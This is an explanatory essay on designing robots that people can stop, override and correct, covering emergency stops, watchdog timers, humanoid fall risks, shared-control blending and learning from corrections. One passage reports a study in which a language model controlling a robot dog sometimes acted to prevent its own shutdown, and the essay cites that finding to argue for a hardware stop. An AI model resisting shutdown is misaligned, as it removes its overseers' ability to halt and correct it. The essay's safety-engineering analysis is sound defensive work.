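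Factory robots have long had a remedy for this. The hand-held controller that engineers use when working close to the machine has an enabling switch, and the robot can move only while they hold that switch in its middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may do either. With a switch like that, kicking the controller away would have stopped the robot.

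The operator holding the stop control may be the one who makes the mistake. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while a staff member was controlling it. She lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). He had a control in his hand throughout, but he had no reason to stop the robot if he thought the girl was far enough away. Her injury didn't become widely known until August 2026. Earlier that summer, makers of humanoids had said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that they knew of no one seriously hurt by one.

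One amusement park deals with this by having an operator and a separate safety person at every show. Staff also move the crowd back before the robot makes any large movement. The park's manager described these precautions in a report on the museum case by the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), and added that the industry has no common standard, so such precautions are voluntary. The same report describes a show in Urumqi in June 2026 where a humanoid's spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. Children were watching close by, and the organisers had put up no barrier.

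### Getting the signal to the robot

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed. Several engineers tried to hold it down and struggled to switch it off, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026).

If a robot stops only when it receives a stop message, a broken link leaves it running. Safety engineers therefore have the controller keep sending an "all is well" message, and the robot stops by itself if none arrives within a set time. The timer that measures the gap is called a watchdog. Wired emergency stops work on the same principle. Pressing the button breaks a normally closed circuit, so a severed cable also stops the machine.

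The designer has to decide how long the watchdog should wait. At 1.5 metres per second, a wait of 0.2 seconds adds 0.3 metres to the stopping distance, and a wait of 2 seconds adds 3 metres. A very short wait would halt a hospital robot every time it passed through weak wireless signal. Ding and colleagues could set theirs to 0.192 seconds or less partly because their robot never left the range of a single wireless access point, whereas a medicine robot has to switch between many.

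The Beijing robot also needed a stop on its body that worked without the radio. Even so, any stop can fail. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* describes another humanoid at the same conference that picked up too much speed on a running track, could neither stop nor turn, and was stopped only by crashing into a barrier.

#### Spoken stops

Many people will shout "stop" before they think to look for a button, and someone with both hands full, or lying on the floor, may have no other way to stop the robot. If the robot takes spoken orders through a language model, the model has to distinguish real warnings from false ones. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that instructions which made robots ignore false alarms also made them ignore real hazards.

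A safe stop therefore needs a channel that bypasses the language model, such as a button wired to the motor controller, rather than better-worded instructions. Once the robot has this channel, its designers can treat a spoken stop as a request to pause. The robot halts at once, whoever is speaking, and resumes after a few seconds if nobody confirms the problem. Given the harms assumed earlier for needless and ignored stops, obeying is worthwhile even if only one shout in fifty is genuine. A small speech recogniser that listens only for a few stop words could trigger the pause without involving the language model. It could not replace the button, because it would miss stop words in some accents and sometimes respond to speech on television.

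Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* found that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, which is another reason for a separate channel. A stop button offers little protection if it only sends a request to software that the model can change. The model cannot prevent a direct cut to the motors' current, which is usually enough to stop a robot on wheels.

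### Coming to rest

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A factory arm whose brakes clamp shut when the current fails |
| 1 | The machine slows under control, and then the power goes off | A delivery robot that brakes in a straight line before its motors switch off |
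| 2 | The machine slows under control, and the power stays on | A delivery robot that waits for somebody to cross the corridor |

ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the machine should end up without power to its motors. It then needs no working software, sensors or electricity to stay where it is.

A walking robot that loses power falls over. Some humanoids weigh close to 90 kilograms, and the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Wall Street Journal that one could fall on a person and crush them. The safe state for an upright walking robot is therefore to stand still and balance, which requires working motors, sensors and control software. Ding and colleagues call the mismatch between walking robots and the older standards the "fail-passive gap".

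For a wheeled robot, stopping sooner is nearly always safer, but a walking robot may topple if it stops too abruptly. It can stop quickly when both feet are on the ground. If the order arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down in the right place first. Its stopping time therefore depends on where it is in its stride, and anyone calculating a safe distance has to assume the order will arrive at the worst point.

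#### The Siemens feasibility study

A study by Ding and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how far existing safety equipment can go towards stopping a robot safely. A Unitree G1 robot carried one-inch cubes between two points beside a conveyor, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the edge, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button were both connected to a safety controller, which sent the stop command to the robot by radio. Software on the robot then made its walking program halt the robot and keep it standing balanced.

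To test what happened when communication failed, the team switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired link and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. This behaviour was missing in Beijing. Twelve trials are few, however, and a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of staying upright through all of them.

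Most of the delay came from the robot's legs, which took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop moving. The sensor, controller, radio and receiving software together took about 0.12 seconds at their slowest in normal operation. The total is about 1.1 seconds at worst, or nearly 1.3 if the robot has to wait for the watchdog. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the person. A light curtain therefore has to stand well back from a humanoid, which makes it less useful in a small cell than one might expect.

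Ding and colleagues do not claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level. Engineers can use established methods to calculate how often the light curtain, the button and the safety controller are likely to fail. Engineers can also do this for the last step in a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which the team used for comparison. In that step, two monitored switches cut the power, and their expected rate of dangerous failure is about 1.5 per billion hours.

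Nobody has a comparable figure for the robot's balancing software, which is proprietary. The onboard computer that receives the stop order has no safety rating, so it is also outside the part of the system that can be certified. The robot also had a laser scanner that stopped it in front of obstacles, but the team left the scanner out of the safety argument because they had not established how reliable it was. They planned to measure false stops and the full range of stopping distances in a later study.

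They were also cautious about the category of their stop, suggesting that it resembles category 1. That would fit if the robot eventually switched its motors off. If it stands under power until somebody resets it, the stop seems closer to category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop. A humanoid that could halt, sit or kneel, and only then cut its power would fit category 1 better, though it would have to keep its balance for longer before reaching a position from which it could not fall.

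The thrashing robot in Beijing was already on its back, so a command to stand balanced was useless and cutting the power would have been safer. A walking robot's stop control therefore has to make it halt and keep its balance if it is upright, and cut its power if it is on the ground. A person standing over it should also be able to cut the power by hand, in case its sensors misjudge which way up it is.

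Manufacturers have developed their own solutions. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself instead of toppling outwards. Agility's robots work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate mounts its robots' arms on a wheeled base, with the heavy battery at the bottom. Wheels are a strong choice for a hospital ward with level floors and lifts because they let the designer use a simple stop that engineers already know how to certify.

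#### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Existing standards fit balancing robots badly. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobile robots, and that ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

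ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group. By mid-2026 the responsible ISO committee was reviewing a committee draft. A wider round of comments and voting comes next, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. A second part will cover how companies install these robots in particular workplaces.

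The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover the restaurant in Cupertino or the museum in Xiangyang. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely by remote. Many of the humanoids that members of the public meet will therefore remain outside it, and a restaurant or museum that wants a humanoid has to rely on other standards, such as ISO 13482, or on its own precautions.

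### Keeping the robot stopped, and starting it again

After an emergency stop, the robot must not move again just because the danger appears to have passed. The person who pressed the button may be kneeling beside the wheels to free a patient's tube. In the Siemens cell, the operator had to clear the light curtain or release the button, then separately confirm the restart on a screen.

After an ordinary protective stop, a medicine robot on a ward can reasonably start moving again by itself once its path is clear, provided its sensors can detect this reliably. It stops whenever somebody steps in front of it, so requiring a manual reset each time would constantly interrupt the nurses. The Siemens cell required a manual reset even after an automatic stop, because a person who had walked through the light curtain could be standing inside, out of the beams.

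Anyone may press the stop button, but only an operator should reset the robot. The operator should be able to see the robot and the floor around it, because a technician who resets it from a map in another building can't tell whether somebody's hand is under the chassis. The robot also shouldn't resume its task immediately after a reset. Ding and colleagues note that stopping a robot while it is picking something up may leave the object in an uncertain position, so the robot needs to check its grip and surroundings before it continues. The medicine robot should check whether its drawer is shut and whether it is still where its map places it, since somebody may have pushed it.

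If everybody can reach the stop button, some people will press it when nothing is wrong. Suppose a child presses it for fun while the robot is in the corridor, carrying a drug that a patient needs in ten minutes. The robot stays stopped until someone resets it. If the drawer also locks when the robot stops, the patient may not get the drug in time. The nurse should be able to open the drawer with a key or a code while the robot is stopped, and take the drug to the patient herself.

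The designer also has to consider where the robot might stop. Brakes that lock when the power goes off keep a robot from rolling down a ramp, but they can also leave it stuck in front of a fire door or a patient's bed. Staff need a mechanical brake release so they can push it out of the way with the motors still off. Without one, if a relative presses the red button as the robot enters the day room, the robot will block the doorway until a nurse comes to reset it.

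## Letting people redirect a robot without stopping it

Pressing the red button at the day room door leaves the robot in the doorway. The relative who pressed it wanted the robot to go elsewhere, so the robot has to keep moving while she directs it. A designer can allow this through switching, where either the person or the robot steers at any moment, or through blending, where software mixes their commands many times a second. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) adds indirect blending, where the software solves an optimisation problem, for instance to find a small change to the person's command that avoids a collision.

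### Blending commands or switching control

Many blending systems use the weighted sum given earlier, in which the arbitration weight, α, is the robot's share of the command. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that α should vary with the situation, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and who the user is.

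Blending suits people who find steering hard work. A person using a joystick can usually move a robot arm in only two or three directions at once, and has to switch modes to reach the others. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), 18 people used a joystick-controlled arm to move two objects onto pedestals. They finished sooner and moved the joystick much less with blended help than when they steered alone.

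But averaging a safe human command with a safe robot command can give an unsafe path. Suppose a nurse steers the medicine robot to the left of an empty bed while its planner aims to the right. Both routes are clear, but with α at 0.5 the robot drives into the bed. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes this objection to blending in general.

Switching avoids the averaging, but it requires some way to decide when to switch. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a software copilot that takes over only when its own command is better than the person's for every goal the person might have. They tested it on a computer game in which players land a rocket at one of nine sites. The copilot steps in if the player is tipping the rocket over, because that is a mistake wherever the player wants to land. It doesn't step in if the player drifts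 left, because that might be right for some of the sites.

Eight people played the game alone and with each of two copilots. Alone, they landed on target in 14 per cent of attempts. This rose to 68 per cent with a copilot that adjusted every command, and to 92 per cent with the copilot that stepped in selectively. The always-on copilot crashed less often than the selective one, in 3.6 per cent of attempts against 8.2. However, 28 per cent of its flights ended outside the target or ran out of time, because it prevented crashes partly by stopping people from landing where they wanted.

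### How confidence in a wrong goal takes control away

Many systems raise the weight as the software becomes more confident about what the person wants. This works badly when the person wants something the designers left out.

Suppose a woman with an arm mounted on her wheelchair is reaching for a photograph at the left end of a shelf. The software lists only a cup and a phone as possible targets, both further right, and it has settled on the cup. She pushes the joystick left at 0.2 metres per second, and the robot's own command is 0.3 metres per second to the right. With α at 0.7, the result is:

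0.3 × 0.2 left + 0.7 × 0.3 right = 0.06 left + 0.21 right = 0.15 metres per second to the right

When she pushes away from the cup, the arm keeps moving towards it if α is above 0.4. At 0.4 the two commands cancel out and the arm stands still. The arm moves away from the cup only when α is below 0.4.

It may seem odd that the software could be confident about the cup when she is pushing the other way. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, explain how this happens. The software works out how likely her movements would be if she wanted each object on its list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Say her movements have a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 if she wants the cup and 1 in 100,000 if she wants the phone. Both are terrible explanations, but the cup is a hundred times better than the phone:

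probability of the cup = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

Because the photograph isn't on the list, nothing she does with the joystick can make the robot consider it more probable. Her resistance can only change which of the wrong objects the robot considers most probable. If the photograph were on the list, each push to the left would make it more probable and the cup less so, and the robot would soon correct its mistake.

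Zurek and colleagues checked this by feeding a simulated arm an ideal path to an unlisted goal. The calculated probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a weight based on that probability would have left the user with no control. Basing the weight on distance is more robust, but it still fails when the path to the real goal passes close to a listed one.

Belsare and colleagues found out what this is like for the person. In one of their tasks, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and one version of the software knew only about the two in front. It calculated its confidence in each listed object like this:

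confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the person's push + 0.7 × closeness to the object

Agreement runs from 1, for a full push towards the object, to −1, for a full push away. Closeness is 1 at the object and falls towards 0 with distance. Because closeness counts for more than agreement, a full push away still leaves a confidence of 0.4 when the hand is right beside the wrong object.

People did much worse with this help than without it. On seven-point scales, they rated their frustration at 5.3, compared with 1.6 when steering alone, and their trust in the robot at 2.1, compared with 4.3. None of the 18 participants preferred the help. One thought the task was impossible because the arm kept swinging between the two objects represented in its software. According to Belsare and colleagues, people could finish the task only because the software never raised α above 0.8.

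### Lowering the robot's share

Zurek and colleagues' remedy is to ask how well each goal explains the person's movements by itself, instead of how it compares with the other goals. The software adds up the cost of the path so far and of the cheapest way to finish from here, then subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The remainder is the cost that the person has wasted if this really is their goal. Leaving out a small constant that they add to the denominator, the calculation is:

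confidence = (number of time steps × dimensions of the command) ÷ (2 × wasted cost)

α = 1 − 1 ÷ confidence, or 0 if the confidence is below 1

Suppose the woman has been steering for 20 time steps in three dimensions. If she wanted the cup and had wasted a cost of only 6, the confidence would be 60 ÷ 12 = 5 and α would be 0.8. But she is heading for the photograph, so measured against the goal of reaching the cup, she has wasted, say, 60. The confidence is then 0.5, so α drops to 0 and she has full control of the arm, even though the robot still doesn't know what she wants.

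Eleven people tried this with a simulated arm. When their goal was on the robot's list, the method worked about as well as ordinary blending. When it wasn't, they made fewer errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no help. They then demonstrated the missing task five times so that the robot could add it to its list. On a harder task, pouring from a cup, the robot's help after the demonstrations saved them considerable effort.

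Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a shaky operator heading for a listed goal can look like one heading for an unlisted goal. The method might therefore withdraw help from people with severe tremors, who need it most.

The robot can also keep its list of possible goals up to date. Belsare and colleagues put a camera on the arm's wrist to find the objects in front of it, and people then did far better on the task with the hidden target. A camera can add an object such as a photograph to the list, but not a goal such as keeping the arm out of somebody's line of sight. Even with the better list, 38 per cent of people preferred to do that task unaided, and three of the 18 preferred no help on any task.

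The weight on the robot's command, α, can also depend directly on the person's push. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lowers α when the person's command points in a different direction from the robot's, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes hard. By its formula, a gentle push in the direction a confident robot is already going leaves α at about 0.9. A full push lowers it nearly to 0 however confident the robot is, and even a gentle push in the opposite direction does the same. Under this rule, the woman reaching for her photograph would get control without the software having to work out that anything was missing.

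The robot would also follow her quickly. On a simulated coffee-making task, the arm typically matched the operator's command 0.2 seconds after they began to intervene, compared with 0.15 seconds when they took over completely. With α fixed at 0.5, it took 1.15 seconds. Blending need not make an override slow, as long as the weight shifts toward the operator when they intervene.

Some refinements don't help when the person's goal isn't on the robot's list. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a method that gives the person more control where the robot sees several options, such as two ways round an obstacle. That would help at the junction between the day room and the corridor, but not where the robot sees only one way to go. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior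 Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) compare the person's behaviour with a stored set and respond to the whole range of possibilities instead of only the most likely one. They tested this in simulation and say it can't identify behaviour outside the set.

### A full override within limits

The surest remedy is a control that removes the robot's command from the mixture altogether. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, built one for a two-armed robot that drills holes and fixes brackets to a façade. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and squeezes a grip button on a hand controller to override the robot. The software then chooses between three cases:

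- If somebody has pressed the emergency stop, or a safety interlock has tripped, the robot gets no motion command.
- If the operator is squeezing the grip, the robot gets the operator's command, after a safety filter.
- Otherwise it gets the blended command, after the same filter.

The filter enforces limits on speed, force and the space in which the arms may move. The arms can go no faster than 0.15 metres per second when the operator steers them, or 0.08 when they are touching something. If a command breaks a limit, the filter may trim it, reject it, stop the robot or make it pull back along a set path. The operator's command to move left at 0.2 metres per second would therefore be trimmed to 0.15 metres per second in the same direction, whatever motion the robot had planned.

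Chen and colleagues compared a robot drilling holes on its own with one that people helped to steer. Ten people who had never steered a robot this way drilled into a concrete plate in a laboratory copy of a building site. They chose the target and brought the drill near it, then the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. They could correct the robot, retry or override it. Each figure is based on 100 attempts.

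| Condition | Success with shared control | Success with the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| A quarter of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
| Half the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| Three quarters of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |
| Other objects moving in the workspace | 74% | 42% |

The robot did better alone than with a person's help in normal conditions and when a quarter of the view was blocked. When more of the view was blocked or other objects were moving, it did far better with help. The figures don't isolate the effect of the override button, because the operators could also choose a new target or restart a step. They also had to steer the drill into position on every attempt, so the override alone doesn't explain the lower figure with help in normal conditions.

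Success also depended on which tasks the operators took over. Attempts succeeded 88 per cent of the time when operators chose the target and made the rough approach but left the rest to the robot, compared with 72 per cent when they also had to align the drill. An override is most useful when it lets a person choose where the robot should work without making them do the fine positioning.

#### When limits help and when they trap people

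Limits on speed and force protect people from a mistaken override. An operator in a headset can see the drill, but may have little sense of how hard it is pressing. A nurse who grabs the medicine robot's handle in a hurry may not see the patient coming round the corner. In these cases the limit guards against something the person can't perceive, and it delays them only slightly.

A limit gets in a person's way when it relies on the same assumptions they are trying to override. Suppose somebody collapses in the corridor and the nurse wants the medicine robot out of the way. The nearest free space is a storeroom that the robot's map marks as out of bounds. A speed limit would slow her down slightly, but a limit on the robot's workspace would stop it at the storeroom door, where it would block the resuscitation team.

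Designers can reduce this risk by distinguishing between limits that protect people and limits that only record where they expected the robot to work. The speed cap belongs in the safety filter, but the storeroom boundary belongs there only if there is a danger behind the door, such as a staircase. Otherwise, an operator should be able to push the robot past the boundary.

The operator's options also depend on the stage of the task. While the construction robot is drilling or driving in a screw, the only override that Chen and colleagues list is the emergency stop, which halts the arms and locks them. This limit is reasonable because moving an arm sideways with the drill in the wall could snap the bit. But if the operator sees water running out of the hole and wants the drill out, an emergency stop would leave it in. The robot pulls back by itself when the motor current suggests a jam, but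 a burst pipe may not raise the current. The controller's buttons for starting and stopping the tools may give her a gentler option. It would be better to let her order the robot to back straight out at any stage.

Backing out along a set path suits a drill in a wall, but it could drag somebody whose sleeve has caught in the gripper. In that case, the person needs to be able to choose which way the robot moves while the force limit stays on.

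Letting go of the grip can also cause problems. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the blended command returns once the override ends, so if the operator has moved the arm without changing its target, the arm may go straight back. The nurse who has pushed the medicine robot into the storeroom needs it to stay there until somebody sends it on.

### Proposals and vetoes

A person can also redirect a robot before it moves. The robot in the off-switch game allows this by announcing an action and waiting for an answer. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) divide the exchange into three stages: the robot proposes an action, the person evaluates it, and one of them carries out the result. They model the evaluation separately from the action's physical effects, so a designer can change how approval works without rewriting everything else.

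They distinguish advice from authorisation. When a person accepts advice, she carries out the action herself, whereas the robot carries out a proposal she authorises. If she rejects either, she chooses what to do and does it herself. Having to do the work could discourage people from saying no. If the medicine robot proposes going through the day room and the nurse's only alternative is to steer it down the corridor by hand, she may approve the proposal. A screen that offers "day room, one minute" and "corridor, three minutes" makes rejecting the robot's proposal as easy as approving it.

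Shekhar and colleagues use a choice between three bridges to illustrate the value of asking. The person and the robot get different immediate rewards from each bridge, followed by the same uncertain later reward.

| Bridge | Immediate reward to the person | Immediate reward to the robot | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
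| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

The person is short-sighted and counts later rewards at a fifth of their value, so if left alone she takes bridge 1, which is worth 16.6 to her. The robot counts them at nearly full value and takes bridge 3, worth about 120. If it instead advises her to take bridge 2 and she accepts, the result is worth about 132. With a probability p that she accepts:

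value of advising = p × 132 + (1 − p) × 16.6

This exceeds 120 only if p is at least 0.90. Advising is worth 126 if she is paying attention and accepts 95 per cent of the time, but only 40 if she is distracted and accepts 20 per cent of the time, in which case the robot would do better to decide alone.

That threshold depends heavily on whose rewards the designer counts. The 120 is based on the robot's rewards and the 132 on the person's. If one scores every bridge by the person's rewards and takes the longer view throughout, bridge 1 is worth about 23, bridge 2 about 132 and bridge 3 about 85. Advising is then better than leaving the robot to decide as long as she accepts at least 57 per cent of the time. The example also assumes that she is wrong to refuse, whereas on the afternoon of the death the nurse's refusal would be the most valuable part of the exchange.

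In a simulation on a small grid, Shekhar and colleagues let the acceptance rate vary with the person's attention. Beside one bridge, that rate rose from 0.56 to 0.92. Beside another, low attention changed the best advice, and the planner suggested a different move instead of the bridge. No people took part, and the acceptance rates came from a formula.

A robot that proposes an action also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. If the medicine robot waits for a yes, it stays at the junction until someone replies. If it goes ahead unless somebody objects within ten seconds, it enters the day room whenever the nurse is too busy to object. Shekhar and colleagues allow for a separate recovery behaviour when the exchange breaks down. On the ward, the robot could take the corridor, which is slower but unlikely to upset anyone.

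### Corrections that outlast the push

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that shared control lets a person correct the robot's motion for the moment without changing its long-term behaviour. Many robots that people can push by hand also learn nothing from the correction. They give way like a spring, then return to the planned path when the person lets go.

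*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a person's push on a robot as evidence that the robot's plan was wrong. In the paper's example, a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee to a table, and the person sitting there thinks it is too high. She pushes the arm down, and it stays low for the rest of the trip. An arm that only gave way like a spring would rise again, so she would have to keep pushing.

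The robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the mug and the angle at which it tilts. It knows the features but not the weights that the person would choose. When she pushes, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two paths. Writing the weights as costs, the update is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

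Suppose the weight on height is 0.2, the planned path has an average height of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her push lowers that average to 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the new weight is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.5. The robot now penalizes height 2.5 times as heavily, so it plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-jointed arm that started with the wrong weights. In one, people taught it to do the task correctly by pushing it partway through, and they preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. In simulations, this quick way of updating the weights did almost as well as a much slower calculation of the best possible response.

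The other study dealt with clumsy pushes. It is hard to move a seven-jointed arm in exactly one way, so somebody who pushes the mug down may also tilt it. A robot that learns from every part of the push would wrongly learn that the person wants the mug tilted. Losey and colleagues compared this robot with one that changes only the weight that best matches the push, to reduce unintended learning. The drawback is that somebody who wants to change two things has to push twice.

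#### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

Changing one weight at a time doesn't solve the missing-feature problem, where the person cares about something that has no weight. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot has no feature for that, but it has one for distance from the table, which her push also changed. It would therefore learn that she cares about the arm's distance from the table.

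Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the robot learn less from such a push. The software works out the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the woman only wanted the arm nearer the table, she would have pushed about that hard, in roughly that direction. If she used much more force than she needed, she was probably after something else. In symbols:

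confidence = k ÷ (2λ × (force used² − smallest sufficient force²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. If k is 3, λ is 1 and the smallest sufficient force is 2, a push with a force of 2.1 gives a confidence of 3 ÷ 0.82, or about 3.7. A push with a force of 5 gives 3 ÷ 42, or about 0.07.

The software uses earlier training data on how often each level of confidence occurs when a push concerns a known feature and when it concerns something else. It calculates from these frequencies the probability that the current push concerns a known feature, then multiplies the update by that probability. If the probability is 5 per cent, a change of 0.3 in the weight shrinks to 0.015.

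The arm therefore doesn't learn a false preference about tables, but Bobu and colleagues stress that it doesn't learn to keep away from her either. She will have to push it again next time. A robot that detects such a push could at least ask her what was wrong.

#### Exceptions that turn into rules

One afternoon, a patient's drip line hangs on the side of the bed where the medicine robot usually stops, so the nurse pushes the robot half a metre further out. If the robot learns from pushes, it gives more weight to keeping its distance from beds, and that evening it stops out of reach at every bed on the ward.

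The method from Bobu and colleagues wouldn't prevent this. The robot has a feature for distance from beds, and the nurse's push fits it perfectly, so the software is right about what she wanted. It is wrong only about how long she wanted it and for which beds, because the update rule includes neither. Losey and colleagues count generalising as a strength of their approach, since an arm that a person has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next. But when a person means a correction as an exception, the robot will still apply it as a rule.

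Whether the robot should keep a correction depends on how much trouble each mistake causes. If it forgets a correction that the nurse meant to be permanent, she has to push the robot again. If it keeps one that she meant for a single afternoon, colleagues who never saw the drip line have to work out why the robot is misbehaving. Suppose the second mistake causes five times as much trouble as the first. Then the robot should keep the correction only if the chance that she meant it to last exceeds 5 in 6. A single push is rarely such strong evidence, so a sensible default is to apply the correction for the current run and then drop it.

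Corrections that protect somebody should have a different default. If forgetting one would put a patient at risk, a harm scored at 100, the robot should keep the correction whenever the chance that it should last exceeds 1 in 21. The robot should then keep its distance until somebody tells it otherwise.

### Spoken corrections

The nurse could settle this by saying "just this bed, until the drip is out". Speech and pushing suit different parts of a correction. A push shows the robot exactly which way to move and roughly how far, but not why or for how long. A sentence can easily add both, though a phrase like "not so close" doesn't specify how close, or to what.

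It therefore makes sense to combine them. The nurse pushes the robot to where she wants it, and its screen displays the questions "This bed only?" and "Until when?" She can answer aloud or by tapping. If she doesn't answer, the correction expires at the end of the run. The robot should repeat its interpretation of her answers before storing anything, because a mishearing does more harm the longer it stays in effect. A permanent change would become a local rule, and other people on the ward may want a say in it.

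People can also use speech to change how much help they get. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes an exploratory study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries used speech to adjust the function that divides control between them and an assistive device. This lets somebody who is fighting the robot ask for a smaller α directly, without waiting for the software to detect the conflict. Belsare and colleagues point out that many disabled people can't use spoken language to control a machine. They need the same adjustment on a switch or a dial.

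### Training a robot on people's interventions

A robot that runs on a learned model may have no weight for height or distance to adjust. Its designers can instead record people's interventions and use them as training data. Usually, a person watches the robot attempt a task. When the robot makes a mistake, the person takes full control, corrects it and hands control back. The designers then retrain the model on the recording and repeat the process.

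The one change Smith and colleagues made was to blend the person's command with the robot's when the person stepped in, using the adjustable weight described above, and have the model learn from the mixture. They compared this with complete takeovers on two tasks with a real arm: putting a can in a cupboard and shutting the door, and scooping almonds into a bag. Two of the researchers supplied the corrections over five rounds. Afterwards the robot did each task 20 times by itself.

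| Task | Success after blended corrections | Success after complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a cupboard | 70% | 40% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag | 50% | 15% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the comparisons are 14 successes against 8 and 10 against 3, and the size of the advantage is uncertain. The differences were smaller in three simulated tasks: 27 per cent against 19 for making coffee, 12 against 5 for thawing food in a microwave, and about 90 per cent for both methods for simply picking up an object and putting it down.

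Blending may help because it keeps the robot's movements close to those it was trained on. When a person takes over completely, the arm tends to jerk at the changeover and move in ways unlike its earlier training. With blended corrections, changeovers were 57 per cent smoother and paths were 14 per cent closer to the existing data.

The people who correct a robot on a ward will rarely be roboticists, so the results from 14 novices matter more here. They completed the tasks faster with blending, although they didn't report that it felt smoother or less tiring. Training on their blended corrections improved the robot on both tasks, but less than training on the researchers' corrections did. On the almond task, training on the novices' complete takeovers reduced the robot's success to zero. A hospital that retrained its robot on every intervention by a nurse could therefore make it worse.

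This kind of training can also teach a robot to repeat what was meant as an exception. Smith and colleagues drew half their training examples from interventions and half from the original demonstrations, so a short intervention can count for as much as many minutes of ordinary work. On the real arm, they left out the stretches in which nobody stepped in. Including them made the robot worse, evidently because it wasn't always doing well when nobody corrected it.

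People could delete a weight on distance from beds, but they can't directly delete what such a model learned on the afternoon of the drip line. Smith and colleagues restart each round of training from the original model, using all the interventions collected so far. If a hospital did the same and labelled each recording with its date and reason, it could remove that afternoon's recordings and retrain the robot.

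## Bringing in a person when the robot meets something unforeseen

Every correction described so far began when someone watching the robot saw it going wrong. But if the medicine robot comes to a locked fire door at three in the morning and nobody is in the corridor, it has to notice the problem itself and call someone.

Five things have to go right. First, the robot has to detect that it can't handle the situation. Second, it has to reach a safe state, which here means waiting against the wall and not across the doorway. Third, it has to contact somebody who can help. A technician in another building can tell that a sensor has failed, but only the ward staff know why the door is locked. Fourth, the helper needs enough context to answer, such as where the robot is, what it was about to do, what its drawer holds and when the drug is due. Fifth, the robot has to take back control afterwards,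 and it needs a record of what the helper changed.

### Deciding when to ask

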